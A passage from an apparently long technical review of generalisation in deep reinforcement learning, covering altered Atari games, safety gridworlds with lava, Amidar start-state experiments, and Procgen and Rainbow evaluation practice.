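| StarGunner: no mountains | 59,269 → 50,838 | 31,894 → 24,688 | 55,411 → 9,726 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 | 2,436 → 2,937 |

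People scored higher on the changed version than on the original in 13 of the 15 games, all except Bank Heist and Ms. Pac-Man. DQN scored lower on the changed version in 14. It beat the human players on 14 of the original games but on only two of the changed ones, Space Invaders and StarGunner.

Some changes also alter how many points are on offer. Even an agent that moves at random scores about 2,060 as Obelix, compared with about 220 in the original Asterix. Blüml and colleagues therefore subtract the random agent's score in each version before comparing them:

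change = [(new score − random score in new version) − (old score − random score in old version)] ÷ |old score − random score in old version|

In Pong, a random agent scores about −20.6 in both versions. DQN scored 39.6 points above random before the change and 5.6 above it afterwards, a fall of 86 per cent. A fall of 100 per cent would mean playing no better than random. The human players improved by about 55 per cent on the same measure, though they still lost heavily.

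The human players were beginners, so whether their scores rose or fell is more informative than how high they were. In Boxing, for instance, after the player's own character turned red, people scored −1 and the agents scored between −7 and −1. The people had also scored close to zero before the change, whereas the agents had been winning almost every exchange.

The comparison also favours people over agents. Everyone played the changed version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice on the original, and had 15 minutes to adapt to it, while the agents' weights were frozen. The human estimates are also rough because each game had eight or nine players on average. For the changed version of Frostbite, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1,369 to 15,306.

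### Value-based and policy-gradient agents fail alike

PPO does not learn Q-values, yet it coped no better than DQN on most of these games. PPO and i-DQN each scored lower on 14 of the 15 changed versions than on the originals. In Lazy Enemy, PPO and DQN both fell to −15. Blüml and colleagues also summarise ten of their agents, some pixel-based and some object-based, on a scale where random play is 0 and a human reference score is 1. All ten scored lower overall on the changed versions, by between 0.2 and 1.4. Either kind of algorithm can learn shortcuts when trained on one version of a game, so this failure alone is not an argument against DQN.

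Space Invaders is a possible exception. When the shields were moved by three pixels, DQN lost 91 per cent of its advantage over random play and i-DQN about 70 per cent, while PPO lost 19 per cent and IMPALA 29 per cent. With a shift of a single pixel, DQN still lost 70 per cent and PPO's score rose slightly. Small errors in Q-values can change which action is ranked highest, which might make value-based agents more sensitive here. However, the agents also differ in their networks and in how well they played the original game, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using Q-values.

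IMPALA did better than the other agents in Pong and in Freeway with stopped cars. Network design alone cannot explain this, because the PPO agent used an IMPALA-style image-processing network and failed in both games. The Freeway ranking also depends on the variant chosen for the main comparison. In another variant, where the cars stop at the edge of the screen, PPO scores 39, C51 34 and IMPALA only 11.

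The effect of the input representation is clearer, because the researchers could change it while keeping PPO as the algorithm. Four of the agents receive masks or layers that mark where the objects are. Three of them get no original colours, while the fourth sees the objects' own pixels on a blank background. With a red player in Boxing, the four scored between 80 and 96, while PPO on pixels scored −1. In a recoloured River Raid, they scored between 7,638 and 8,042, against 368 for PPO on pixels. In Lazy Enemy, they scored between 3 and 17. The agent that sees the objects' own pixels was still sensitive to colour. A red paddle and ball in Breakout cut its score from 216 to 99 but hardly affected the other three.

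Giving an agent object information does not by itself remove the Pong shortcut. Another PPO agent receives a list of object types and positions, so it need not find the ball on the screen, but its score still fell from 19 to −20. The ball and the opponent's paddle move together throughout training, so the agent cannot tell which one to follow, even with a precise description of both.

The colour results suggest a different weakness from the one in Pong. These networks receive the screen in greyscale, so turning the player red changes only its brightness. An agent whose filters respond to one brightness may fail to detect its own character, even if its strategy is sound. In Breakout, DQN scored 123 with the original colours and 144 with red bricks, but only 4 with a red paddle and ball.

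### Changes that also remove the reward

Several of these changes remove rewards that the agent trained on, although the argument for easier versions assumes that they only make the same goal easier to reach. Seaquest mainly rewards shooting enemies, so an agent that has learned to shoot can earn almost no points without them. In Kangaroo, the player climbs to rescue a young kangaroo but also earns points for punching monkeys. An agent can score thousands of points without learning the rescue, and it scores zero when the monkeys are removed.

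The agents in these games learned something other than what a person would call the point of the game. They had followed the rewards they found, and the change removed those rewards. They had not mistaken one object for another, as in Pong.

The 2024 experiments help to separate the cases, because Delfosse and colleagues also trained PPO directly on the changed versions. All their agents had 10 million frames of training:

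| Game and change | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on change | Trained and tested on change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: Lazy Enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 |
| Boxing: one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| Freeway: all cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| Space Invaders: no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 |
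| Donkey Kong: no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 |

Agents can learn the first five games in their changed form, so the low transfer scores are real failures to generalise. Pong is the clearest example, since Lazy Enemy was no harder for PPO than the original once PPO had trained on it. Training on the safer versions of Kangaroo and Donkey Kong did not help at all. Human players averaged 12,200 in Kangaroo and 50,000 in Donkey Kong, so points were available, but PPO never found them. This suggests an exploration problem, because with the dangers removed, an agent may have to complete a long climb before it sees any reward.

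A different maze in Ms. Pac-Man is not obviously easier either, and people did worse on it. Blüml and colleagues distinguish strict simplifications from changes that leave the difficulty the same. A drop in performance after the second kind of change still shows poor generalisation, but it is less striking than a drop on an easier game.

In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) have since rebuilt more than 45 Atari games in new code, which lets them edit the rules directly. In Kangaroo, for example, they can move the ladders, whose positions the original game does not store in memory. They trained PPO on 15 of the rebuilt games for 10 million steps and tested it on altered versions, and most alterations lowered its score. They caution that some alterations change the objective or the best policy, and recommend reporting results separately for visual changes, new dynamics, new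 rewards and simplifications. They did not test DQN.

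## New layouts in gridworlds and in Amidar

Several of the altered Atari games changed the points or the rules along with the appearance, so a low score could have more than one cause. Two experiments from 2018 and 2019 kept the rules and rewards fixed and changed only the starting state of an episode. One arranged walls, lava and a goal in many ways on a tiny grid. The other changed one thing at a time in the Atari game Amidar, such as the position of a single enemy.

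### Lava on a five-by-five grid

DeepMind (2017) released a set of small grid environments for testing the safety of learning agents. In one, the agent must reach a goal without touching lava. DeepMind found that an agent that had learned to avoid the lava ran straight into it after the lava was moved. This is not very surprising, because an agent trained on a single layout earns the same reward whether it learns to avoid lava or to avoid certain squares. The result does not show how many layouts an agent must train on to learn to avoid lava wherever it is.

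Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, varied the number of training layouts from 1 to 1,000. Each layout has one lava square, one goal square and some walls on a five-by-five grid. Reaching the goal earns 1 point, stepping on the lava loses 1, and either ends the episode. If neither happens within fifty steps, the agent gets nothing. In a version called Full, the agent sees the whole map. In Reveal, it sees a three-by-three area and uncovers the rest as it moves, so it may have to search for the goal. In the zero-shot test, the agent gets one attempt at each unseen layout.

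Kenton and colleagues call a step onto the lava a catastrophe. The catastrophe rate is the share of layouts in which the agent takes such a step, and they report it next to the share of layouts solved. They count running out of time as an acceptable failure. With these rewards,

average score = share solved − share ending in catastrophe

An agent that solves 80 per cent of layouts and times out on the rest has the same average score, 0.80, as one that solves 88 per cent and walks into the lava on 8 per cent. The difference matters a great deal if the lava stands for a real danger. The catastrophe rate is also inadequate on its own, because an agent that never moves has a rate of zero.

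The DQN played almost perfectly on its training layouts, but even with 1,000 of them it still walked into the lava on some unseen layouts and never solved all of them. Kenton and colleagues plot both rates without giving exact values. In Reveal, the scale is marked up to 9 per cent for catastrophes and 75 per cent for solved layouts, so the DQN hit the lava on roughly one unseen layout in ten at worst.

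Perfect play on unseen layouts may only require training on more layouts. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Chiyuan Zhang and others, in which an actor-critic agent generalised perfectly in similar gridworlds after training on 10,000 layouts. The experiment did not measure safety. Researchers built Procgen to study how many generated levels an agent needs in richer games.

Missing information does not explain the catastrophes, because the DQN walked into lava even when the lava was visible. It solved more unseen layouts in Full than in Reveal, as one would expect, but its catastrophe rate was similar in both.

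Small errors in the Q-values cannot explain the moves into the lava either. Kenton and colleagues do not discount rewards, so while the goal is still within reach, every safe move has a true Q-value of 1 and a move into the lava has a true Q-value of −1. For the network to rank the lava above a safe move, its estimate of the difference between them must be off by at least 2, the full gap between the best and worst outcomes. A possible reason is that the network has three fully connected layers and no convolutional ones, so nothing in its design makes it treat lava on one square like lava on another. The lava and the goal can be placed in up to 600 ways, before counting the walls. All of the gridworld agents shared this design, so the experiment can't show how much it mattered.

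### Averaging nine networks and blocking moves

Kenton and colleagues tried several changes to the DQN. The simplest was dropout at a rate of 20 per cent. They also trained an ensemble of nine DQNs independently from different random weights. The agent averages their Q-values for each action and takes the action with the highest average. In a variant, the nine networks vote on the action. If one network's Q-value for stepping into the lava is 2 too high and the others are right, the average is only 0.22 too high, too little to make the agent step in. In one unseen layout, one network gave its highest Q-value to stepping into the lava, but the average still favoured another action. Averaging cannot correct a mistake that all nine networks share.

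As a third change, Kenton and colleagues added a separate danger classifier, which they call a blocker. During training, they stored every state and action with a label for whether a catastrophe immediately followed, then trained a second network to predict that label. At test time, the agent passes its preferred action to the blocker. If the predicted chance of catastrophe is above 50 per cent, the agent tries its next-best action. If the blocker rejects every action, the episode ends.

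The blocker may help because its task is easier than the DQN's. Whether a move leads into lava depends only on the square next to the agent, while a Q-value depends on the whole route to the goal and has to be learned from other estimates. Because the blocker predicts only whether the next move is dangerous, it can stop the last step into danger but not an earlier move that makes disaster inevitable.

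Most of the changes lowered the catastrophe rate, but none brought it to zero. The agent with the blocker had fewer catastrophes than the plain DQN, but it also solved fewer unseen layouts when trained on more than 100. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker was too cautious and stopped some episodes that the agent would have completed. OATML (2019), the Oxford research group behind the work, wrote in a blog post that the changes did not reduce the share of layouts solved, which overstates how well the blocker did without the ensemble.

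The ensemble's benefit did not carry over to a harder game, CoinRun, in which the agent runs and jumps through generated levels towards a coin. In the full version of the paper, *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), combining five PPO agents did not significantly reduce catastrophes. OATML suggests that timing was the cause, because a jump into lava can take about five steps and the agent cannot change course in mid-air. Combining several agents may also produce a sequence of moves that no single agent would have chosen, such as half of one jump followed by half of another.

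Disagreement among the five agents still helped to warn of catastrophes. The researchers tried to predict imminent catastrophes on 1,000 unseen levels so that a person could step in. With 10 training levels and a warning one step ahead, adding the spread of the agents' value estimates to their average improved the predictions. The spread helped less with 200 training levels or a ten-step window, and catastrophes were harder to predict over the longer window in any case.

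Later work on the same safety problem moved away from Q-values. In *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020) use a variety of practice environments to train a model that predicts how the world responds and which states are catastrophic. In a new environment, the agent plans with this model to avoid actions that might be catastrophic while it adapts. It earned more reward with fewer failures than strong competing methods on tasks such as driving and robotic manipulation. This test differs from the gridworld one because the agent keeps learning in the new environment.

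### Three kinds of state

In the lava experiment, the test layouts came from the same random process as the training layouts. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied agents trained from only one starting position, as in most Atari experiments. Because an agent's policy determines its training data, it is hard to say which states are unseen, so they divided states by how the trained agent could reach them.

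On-policy states are those the agent reaches with non-negligible probability when it begins at the usual start and follows its own policy. Off-policy states are ones that some other policy could reach from the same start, but this agent does not. Unreachable states are valid game positions that no policy can reach from that start, such as a Pac-Man board with a single dot missing from a far corner at the first move. A screen of random pixels does not count, because it is not a valid position.

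For each kind of state, Witty and colleagues set two conditions for good generalisation. In the notation used earlier, with Q̂ for the network's prediction, Qπ for the return the agent really gets, and Q* for the best possible return, they are

|Q̂(s, a) − Qπ(s, a)| < δ  and  Q*(s, a) − Qπ(s, a) < β

where δ and β are small numbers. The first condition requires the agent's predictions to be accurate, and the second requires its play to be close to the best possible. An agent could meet one without the other, for instance by correctly predicting that it is about to lose.

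Standard Atari scores measure an agent's performance only in on-policy states. Off-policy states are a stricter test, though the agent may have visited some of them while exploring in training. With enough exploration, even a table of Q-values, which cannot generalise, could become accurate on every reachable state, so only unreachable states are certain to be new to the agent.

In Amidar, the player walks along a grid of lines and earns points for each segment it covers for the first time, while five enemies patrol the grid. In the version used here, touching an enemy ends the episode. Witty and colleagues wrote their own copy of the game, Intervenidar, in which they could set the position of every character and mark any of the 88 line segments as already filled. They trained a DQN with three standard improvements (double Q-learning, a dueling network and prioritised replay) for about 50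 million actions, always from the same start.

To produce off-policy states, they let the game run for 100 to 900 steps before the test. In one version, the agent played those steps itself and then made 10 or 20 random moves. In another, a differently trained agent played first and handed over. In a third, the opening came from recordings of four people playing. To produce unreachable states, they changed the board before the first move by adding a line, filling one to four lines, removing one to four enemies, shifting one enemy along its path, or putting the player in a random place away from the enemies.

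### Scores from ten starting points

The scores come from *Building an Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Lee, 2020), a thesis proposal by one of the researchers. Each is a percentage of the standard agent's score from the normal start. The second agent made 50 random moves at the beginning of each training episode. The last column gives the scores of agents trained on the kind of change being tested.

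| Start of the test | Kind of state | Standard agent | Agent with random openings | Trained on this change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal start | On-policy | 100 | 106 | – |
| After 10 random moves | Off-policy | 100 | 113 | – |
| After 20 random moves | Off-policy | 94 | 112 | – |
| Handover from another agent | Off-policy | 15 | 24 | – |
| Handover from a person | Off-policy | 9 | 13 | – |
| One line added | Unreachable | 62 | 77 | 95 |
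| One to four enemies removed | Unreachable | 38 | 66 | 14 |
| One enemy shifted | Unreachable | 35 | 62 | 75 |
| One to four lines already filled | Unreachable | 10 | 19 | 77 |
| Player in a random place | Unreachable | 6 | 12 | 90 |

The standard agent scored a tenth of its usual points on an Amidar board with a few lines already filled, even though such a board is closer to completion than a fresh one. It mostly stood still, and it often lost without covering a single segment. Agents trained on such boards reached 77 per cent, and those trained with random starting places reached 90, so the positions were playable. Agents trained with enemies removed reached only 14 per cent, which is odd because fewer enemies should make the game easier. The standard agent did better on that variant without having trained on it, so 14 per cent is not a sensible ceiling for it.

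Whether a state is off-policy or unreachable does not predict the scores very well. The standard agent did worse when it took over from another agent in a reachable state than on a board with a line that never existed in training. How much the network's representation of a state differed from its representations of training states mattered more. Witty and colleagues compared the last layer's activity on test states with its activity on training states, and the distances were largest where the agent played worst.

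The agent seems to have learned one route and how to recover from small departures from it. Littman, another of the researchers, describes it in the slides *Assessing the Robustness of Deep RL Algorithms* as having learned a path instead of principles. The set-up made this easy. The enemies move on a fixed timetable, every game begins identically, and the emulator never repeats an action at random, unlike in the experiments with Atari flavours.

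Lee's results for agents saved earlier in training show the agent settling into its route. After 20 million actions, it scored 57 per cent from the normal start and 17 per cent when it first made ten random moves. After 50 million, it scored 100 per cent in both cases. Over the same period, its score fell from 19 to 10 per cent when some lines were already filled, and from 11 to 6 per cent when it started in a random place. Further training made the agent more reliable near its route and worse away from it, which resembles the rise and fall that Farebrother and colleagues saw in Freeway.

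The network also always overestimated the value of off-policy and unreachable states, while its errors from the normal start were small and centred on zero. From a random place, the overestimate was 1.43 times the score the agent went on to earn, a ratio inflated by how low that score was. Measured against the normal score, the overestimate was about 9 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent after 20 random moves. It is not clear that the wrong values caused the bad play, because an agent that gets stuck while its network still predicts the return of a normal game will overestimate its return whatever the reason it got stuck.

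Random opening moves were the best remedy the researchers tried. Witty and colleagues describe the gain on the human handovers and unreachable states as almost twofold, though in Lee's figures it ranges from about 1.2 to 2 times. Even then, the agent earned 12 per cent of the normal score when it started from a random place. Smaller networks helped in some conditions, but mostly by minor amounts that may be noise if each row rests on a single trained network. Agents that generalised better did not necessarily learn faster when the researchers froze their image-processing layers and retrained the rest with enemies that moved by different rules.

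### Handovers in later work

*Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (2023) also reports weakness after handovers, in simulated robots whose controllers were trained with algorithms other than DQN, such as soft actor-critic. Each controller rarely failed from its own states but often failed when it took over from another controller that had been doing well. Controllers trained by the same algorithm visited clearly separate sets of states, and a controller taking over first had to correct the robot's posture to its own. Part of the drop in Amidar may occur because a board that someone else has partly covered offers fewer points than a fresh one, and the Amidar researchers trained no comparison agents for the handovers to rule this out.

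*Explore-Go* (2024) suggests why random openings should help even with positions that no agent can reach. Suppose the background colour varies between levels, and an agent sees only the states along its best route. Certain colours will then happen to go with certain moves, and a network can learn to choose moves by colour instead of position. If the agent also sees the other reachable states, each colour appears with many different correct moves, so colour no longer predicts the right one. This fits the improvement with random openings in Amidar, though *Explore-Go* did not study that game.

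Littman's slides also report a more favourable result for DQN. In a follow-up on CoinRun, limited to levels of one difficulty, a DQN generalised to unseen levels, but less well than PPO. The DQN trained for 20 million steps and PPO for 50 million, so the comparison favours PPO. High prediction error again accompanied failure, and with enough training levels the errors on training and test levels became equal. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2021) kept the original conclusion that DQNs' ability to learn general representations remained in doubt in *Measuring and characterizing generalization in deep reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the Amidar study.

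## Procgen: measuring generalisation with generated levels

The gridworld and Amidar experiments each used one simple game, so it is unclear how far their results extend. Cobbe and colleagues built Procgen to provide many games with nearly unlimited levels for each. Besides CoinRun, the games include Maze, where a mouse looks for cheese, and Miner, where a robot digs for diamonds among falling boulders. The other 13 are similar in size, and all 16 resemble Atari games.

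### From a seed to a level

The level seed fixes every random choice the generator makes, so the same seed always gives the same level. In Maze, the generator picks a size between 3 by 3 and 25 by 25 cells, builds the maze, and chooses the background and object images. In StarPilot, a shooting game, it decides when each enemy appears and what type it is.

Once a level has been generated, the same moves always have the same result, unlike in the Atari flavour experiments. An agent could therefore get a perfect score on a training level by memorising a sequence of moves, and this would show only in its score on new levels.

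In all 16 games, the agent sees a colour screen of 64 by 64 pixels and chooses from the same set of actions, some of which do nothing in some games. Cobbe and colleagues believe that more than 99 per cent of the levels in each game are solvable. The games have an easy and a hard setting, but these only change the mix of levels, and difficulty still varies widely within each setting.

### Training levels, test levels and a common scale

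Cobbe and colleagues recommend training on 500 levels for 200 million steps on the hard setting, and on 200 levels for 25 million steps on the easy setting. They then test agents zero-shot on levels from the full range. Training PPO on one game at the hard setting takes about 24 hours on a graphics processor, compared with about 3 hours at the easy setting. Jesson and Jiang (2024), in *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, describe the easy setting as the one researchers use most.

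Training and test levels use different seeds. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, for instance, uses seeds 0 to 199 for training and an unlimited stream from seed 200 onwards for testing. Over 25 million steps, an agent spends an average of 125,000 steps on each training level, which gives it plenty of time to memorise the level.

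A point in one game is worth more or less than a point in another, so Cobbe and colleagues convert scores to a common scale:

normalised return = (R − R_min) ÷ (R_max − R_min)

R is the agent's average score. R_min is the score of an agent trained without seeing the screen. R_max is the highest possible score in 11 of the games and an estimate of the best achievable average in three more. In StarPilot and FruitBot, where the practical limit is unclear, it is the score PPO reached after 8 billion steps.

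On Miner's easy setting, R_min is 1.5 and R_max is 13. A PPO agent that scores 8.4 on unseen levels therefore has a normalised return of (8.4 − 1.5) ÷ (13 − 1.5) = 0.60.

A normalised return of 0 means that the agent plays no better than one that cannot see. A blind agent can still earn points, such as 5 out of 10 in easy Maze. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, measured random play on eight of the games and found that its normalised return was below 0 in most of them, reaching −0.34 in CoinRun.

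### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game, always for 200 million steps. The agents overfitted to small sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the generalisation gap. The recommended 500 levels are near the point where agents begin to generalise, which leaves room for improvement on the benchmark.

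In many games, training scores also rose as the number of training levels increased beyond a certain point. In supervised learning, a larger training set usually lowers the training score because there is more to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set of levels works as a curriculum, because it includes some easy levels where an agent can find rewards early and learn skills that help it with the harder ones.

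PPO scored 0 in all eight games where it was trained on a single hand-picked hard level for 200 million steps, because an untrained agent is extremely unlikely to come across a reward on those levels. Training on too few levels can therefore cause exploration to fail, as well as causing overfitting.

These results are for PPO, and value-based agents may respond differently to a large set of levels. Rainbow, for example, performed poorly on the full range until Cobbe and colleagues changed its training.

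Network size matters too. The small image-processing network from DeepMind's 2015 work on DQN almost completely failed to learn Procgen, even when trained with PPO. Cobbe and colleagues also tried the larger IMPALA network with one, two and four times the usual number of channels (the separate image filters in each layer). Quadrupling the channels gives about 16 times as many weights. The bigger networks learned faster and did better on unseen levels. A DQN that uses the 2015 network and fails on Procgen may therefore fail because of the network, not because it learns Q-values.

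### Mario levels

Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026), in *Stack more levels*, ran a similar experiment in Super Mario Bros. They trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 50,000 generated levels and tested them on 1,000 others. Every agent earned 1 point for each new stretch of 16 tiles it reached and 5 for finishing the level. The runner earned only these points, while the killer also earned points for defeating enemies and the collector for picking up coins and power-ups. The table shows the percentage of unseen levels that each agent won.

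| Training levels | Runner | Killer | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.1 | 22.2 | 20.2 |
| 1,000 | 46.2 | 54.0 | 53.5 |
| 10,000 | 63.0 | 82.3 | 75.1 |
| 50,000 | 64.8 | 68.0 | 85.5 |

These figures overstate the agents' reliability, because each agent had ten tries at every level and one success counted as a win. An agent with a 10 per cent chance of finishing each level on a single try would win about 65 per cent of levels, since 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. The runner trained on 50,000 levels therefore succeeds on between 10 and 65 per cent of single tries. The same calculation gives 1 to 9 per cent for the runner trained on 100 levels. The two ranges do not overlap, so the ten tries cannot account for the improvement.

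Increasing the number of levels from 10,000 to 50,000 hardly improved the runner and made the killer worse. Arimura and colleagues gave every agent the same total amount of training, so agents trained on 50,000 levels practised each one a fifth as much as those trained on 10,000. They suggest that fighting enemies is riskier than running or collecting and may need more practice to learn reliably. They varied only the number of levels and did not measure how much the levels differed.

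### A fixed sequence of levels

Most Atari games present the same levels in the same order each time. Cobbe and colleagues set up Procgen to work in roughly this way, using the easy setting. In training, every episode began on the same first level. Agents moved on to the next level when they completed one and returned to the first when they failed. The sequence had no end, but agents rarely got past the twentieth level.

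In most games, the agents became competent on the first several levels, and their training scores rose as if the agents were learning to play. Cobbe and colleagues then tested them on random sequences of levels and found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

The Procgen results help to interpret the DQN's low score from level 5 of Hero in the Atari flavours. That score could reflect either memorised routes or a harder maze. Procgen's training and test levels come from the same generator, so the test levels are no harder on average. PPO still failed on them, which makes memorisation a more plausible explanation for Hero, though it is not proof.

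The Atari games average fewer than ten flavours each, too few for a similar test. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), which introduced the flavours, lists 33 modes and two difficulty settings for Asteroids, but the resulting 66 combinations are still fewer than the levels in the smallest Procgen training set. Enduro has only one combination. An experiment on flavours can show that an agent fails on a new one, but not whether it would succeed after training on 10,000 variants.

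### A small gap in Miner

Jiang and colleagues' results on Miner include a small generalisation gap that comes from learning almost nothing. They compared PPO with their own agent, EDE, a value-based method that seeks out states whose Q-values are still uncertain. Both agents trained on 200 easy levels for 25 million steps, and the scores are averages over five runs.

| Game and agent | Training levels | Unseen levels | Gap |
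|---|---|---|---|
| Miner, PPO | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| Miner, EDE | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| BigFish, PPO | 9.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| BigFish, EDE | 27.5 | 22.1 | 5.4 |

EDE's generalisation gap in Miner is only about an eighth of PPO's, but PPO scores 12 times as many points on unseen levels. EDE's training score is below 1.5, the score of an agent that cannot see, so it had learned nothing useful to transfer. Dividing each gap by the training score is also misleading because it makes the agents look similar, with PPO losing 28 per cent of its training score and EDE losing 36 per cent.

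In BigFish, where a fish grows by eating smaller ones, EDE and PPO have almost equal gaps, but EDE scores six times as much on unseen levels. Comparing only the gaps would favour EDE in Miner, where it fails, and miss its large advantage in BigFish.

The gap also depends on how an algorithm chooses its training levels. Jiang and colleagues include results for prioritised level replay, which deliberately trains on levels where the agent does badly. In StarPilot, it scored 2.6 in training and 27.9 on unseen levels, a gap of about −25 that mostly reflects the difficulty of the levels it chose.

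Keshari recommends measuring how a random player scores on the same training and test levels. In the game Heist, PPO agents trained for 25 million steps scored 6.94 on their training levels and 3.00 on unseen ones, while random play scored 3.54 and 3.15 respectively. The agents had learned to play their training levels, but they did no better than chance on new ones. The gap between their training and test scores was 3.9, only slightly larger than PPO's gap of 3.3 in Miner, where PPO plays new levels well.

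### How the agent chooses its moves in the test

During testing, a PPO agent can either sample each action according to the network's probabilities or always take the most probable one. Keshari compared the two methods in Miner, using the same trained networks and unseen levels. The agents scored 5.93 when they sampled actions and 0.60 when they always took the most probable one. Random play scored 1.17.

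Keshari suggests that an agent can get stuck repeating a failed series of moves if it always takes the most probable action, and that a random choice would eventually interrupt the repetition. Keshari did not test this directly. The effect also varied by game, and taking the most probable action gave higher scores in FruitBot.

This matters when researchers compare PPO with a DQN, which normally takes the action with the highest Q-value. Keshari examined the code of 12 earlier Procgen projects. The 11 that tested agents on unseen levels all sampled actions from the policy for their policy-gradient agents, though in nine the test code did not set this explicitly. One project tested its DQN without any random moves, and EDE makes a random move 5 per cent of the time. EDE's score in Miner was lower than Keshari's figure for random play, which could mean the agent got stuck. Keshari studied only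 PPO, so it is unknown how much of the difference between PPO and value-based agents comes from how they choose actions during testing.

### What to report

A useful report of a Procgen result therefore gives the agent's scores on training and unseen levels, a random player's scores on both, and the variation between training runs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) criticises the common practice of comparing average or median scores without showing the uncertainty from having only a few runs. It argues for using the interquartile mean (IQM) and confidence intervals based on repeated resampling.

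Sixteen games with five runs each give 80 normalised scores. The IQM leaves out the lowest 20 and the highest 20 and averages the remaining 40. To get a confidence interval, a program draws five runs at random from each game's five, allowing repeats, and recalculates the IQM. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95 per cent of the results.

Jesson and Jiang use this method. They modified a policy-gradient algorithm called VSOP by enlarging its network and showing it the last 16 screens instead of one. Its IQM on unseen levels rose from 0.43 to 0.70, averaged over five runs. The optimality gap, which is how far scores fall short of 1 on average, dropped from 0.58 to 0.36. This gap measures how well an agent plays, not the difference between its training and test scores.

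The IQM also has a weakness, because it can leave out the games where an agent fails completely. EDE's four lowest normalised scores are in Maze, Heist, Miner and Plunder. Using per-game averages, EDE scores 0.39 on its middle eight games and PPO scores 0.29 on its middle eight. Over all 16 games, the averages are 0.34 and 0.31, so most of EDE's lead disappears. Cobbe and colleagues chose the plain average for Procgen because they had designed the games to be similarly difficult and saw no need to guard against outliers. Reporting each game's score alongside both averages avoids the problem.

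The choice of test levels adds more uncertainty. Unless researchers fix the random seed, Procgen picks different levels for each test run. Keshari compared two network designs by testing the same Heist agents on three selections of levels. The p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the designs were equally good, ranged from 0.028 to 0.27. A researcher who used only one selection could have found the difference significant or not, depending on the levels.

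### What Procgen does not test

Procgen's training and test levels come from the same generator, so an agent that does well on new levels may still fail on a new kind of level. Kirk and colleagues classify Procgen as varying the layout and appearance of levels but not the dynamics or the rewards. It therefore has no equivalent of the Freeway mode that speeds up the traffic, or of the Pong opponent that stops moving.

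Researchers also cannot change one feature at a time, because a seed sets all of them at once. To test whether an agent trained on small mazes can solve large ones, they would have to generate many levels and sort them by size, since researchers cannot tell a maze's size from its seed, or rewrite the generator. Kirk and colleagues point out that the only real choice in a benchmark of this kind is the number of training levels. They prefer environments that generate some details at random but let the researcher control the rest. The Atari flavours and the altered Amidar boards are less varied than Procgen, but they make it easier to tell which change caused a failure.

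An agent can also overfit to the generator. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues (2018) trained actor-critic agents on generated levels of four simple games, then tested them on new generated levels and five human-designed levels. In Frogs, where the player crosses roads and rivers, their best agents won 57 per cent of the hardest generated levels but none of the human-designed ones. In Solarfox, where the player collects gems while avoiding bullets, the agent earned 63 per cent of the maximum on the hardest generated levels and between 45 and 76 per cent on the human-designed ones. The Solarfox result comes from a single training run.

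Transfer therefore depended on how closely the generated levels resembled human-designed ones. Procgen has no human-designed levels for comparison. Training on 100,000 levels would not reveal a failure to transfer to such levels, because the test levels would come from the same generator.

The standard games also demand little memory. Cobbe and colleagues found that agents with and without memory scored about the same. They provide harder versions of several games that show only a small area around the player. Jesson and Jiang's results suggest that whether memory helps depends on the algorithm. Showing the last eight screens to a network designed to process them together improved VSOP in most games, but the same change did not generally help PPO and made it worse in some.

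## DQN and Rainbow on Procgen: training on many levels at once

On Procgen, PPO's main problem is overfitting, since it usually plays its training levels well and new ones badly, whereas value-based agents often do badly even on the levels they train on. In the best-known case, Cobbe and colleagues trained Rainbow on the full range of levels and found that, with its default settings, it learned only trivial behaviour. Better settings fixed much of the problem, but some of the failure remains unexplained.

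Rainbow adds six techniques to DQN. *Beyond The Rainbow* (Clark, Towers and colleagues, 2024) lists them in order of their effect on performance. Prioritised replay trains more often on moves whose value the network predicted badly last time. Multi-step returns use the real rewards from the next three moves and an estimate of the rest. Distributional learning predicts the probability of each possible return instead of a single average. Noisy networks add random noise to the weights to encourage exploration. A dueling network estimates separately how good a state is and how each action compares with the average action there. Double Q-learning chooses the best next action with one copy of the network and values it with another, which reduces overestimation.

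### From one worker to eight

Cobbe and colleagues gave Rainbow the same IMPALA network as PPO and trained it on the hard setting for 200 million steps. The agent played 64 copies of a game at once and stored all its play in one replay buffer. They kept Rainbow's default settings, except for the range of returns that the network could predict.

That range needs adjusting for each game because Rainbow's form of distributional learning cannot represent a return outside fixed limits. In Procgen, the range was 0 to the game's highest score, except in FruitBot, where the lower limit was −5 because the agent loses points for picking up the wrong objects. *Gotta Learn Fast* (2018), a benchmark that uses levels of *Sonic the Hedgehog*, set Rainbow's upper limit to 200 to suit Sonic's larger rewards.

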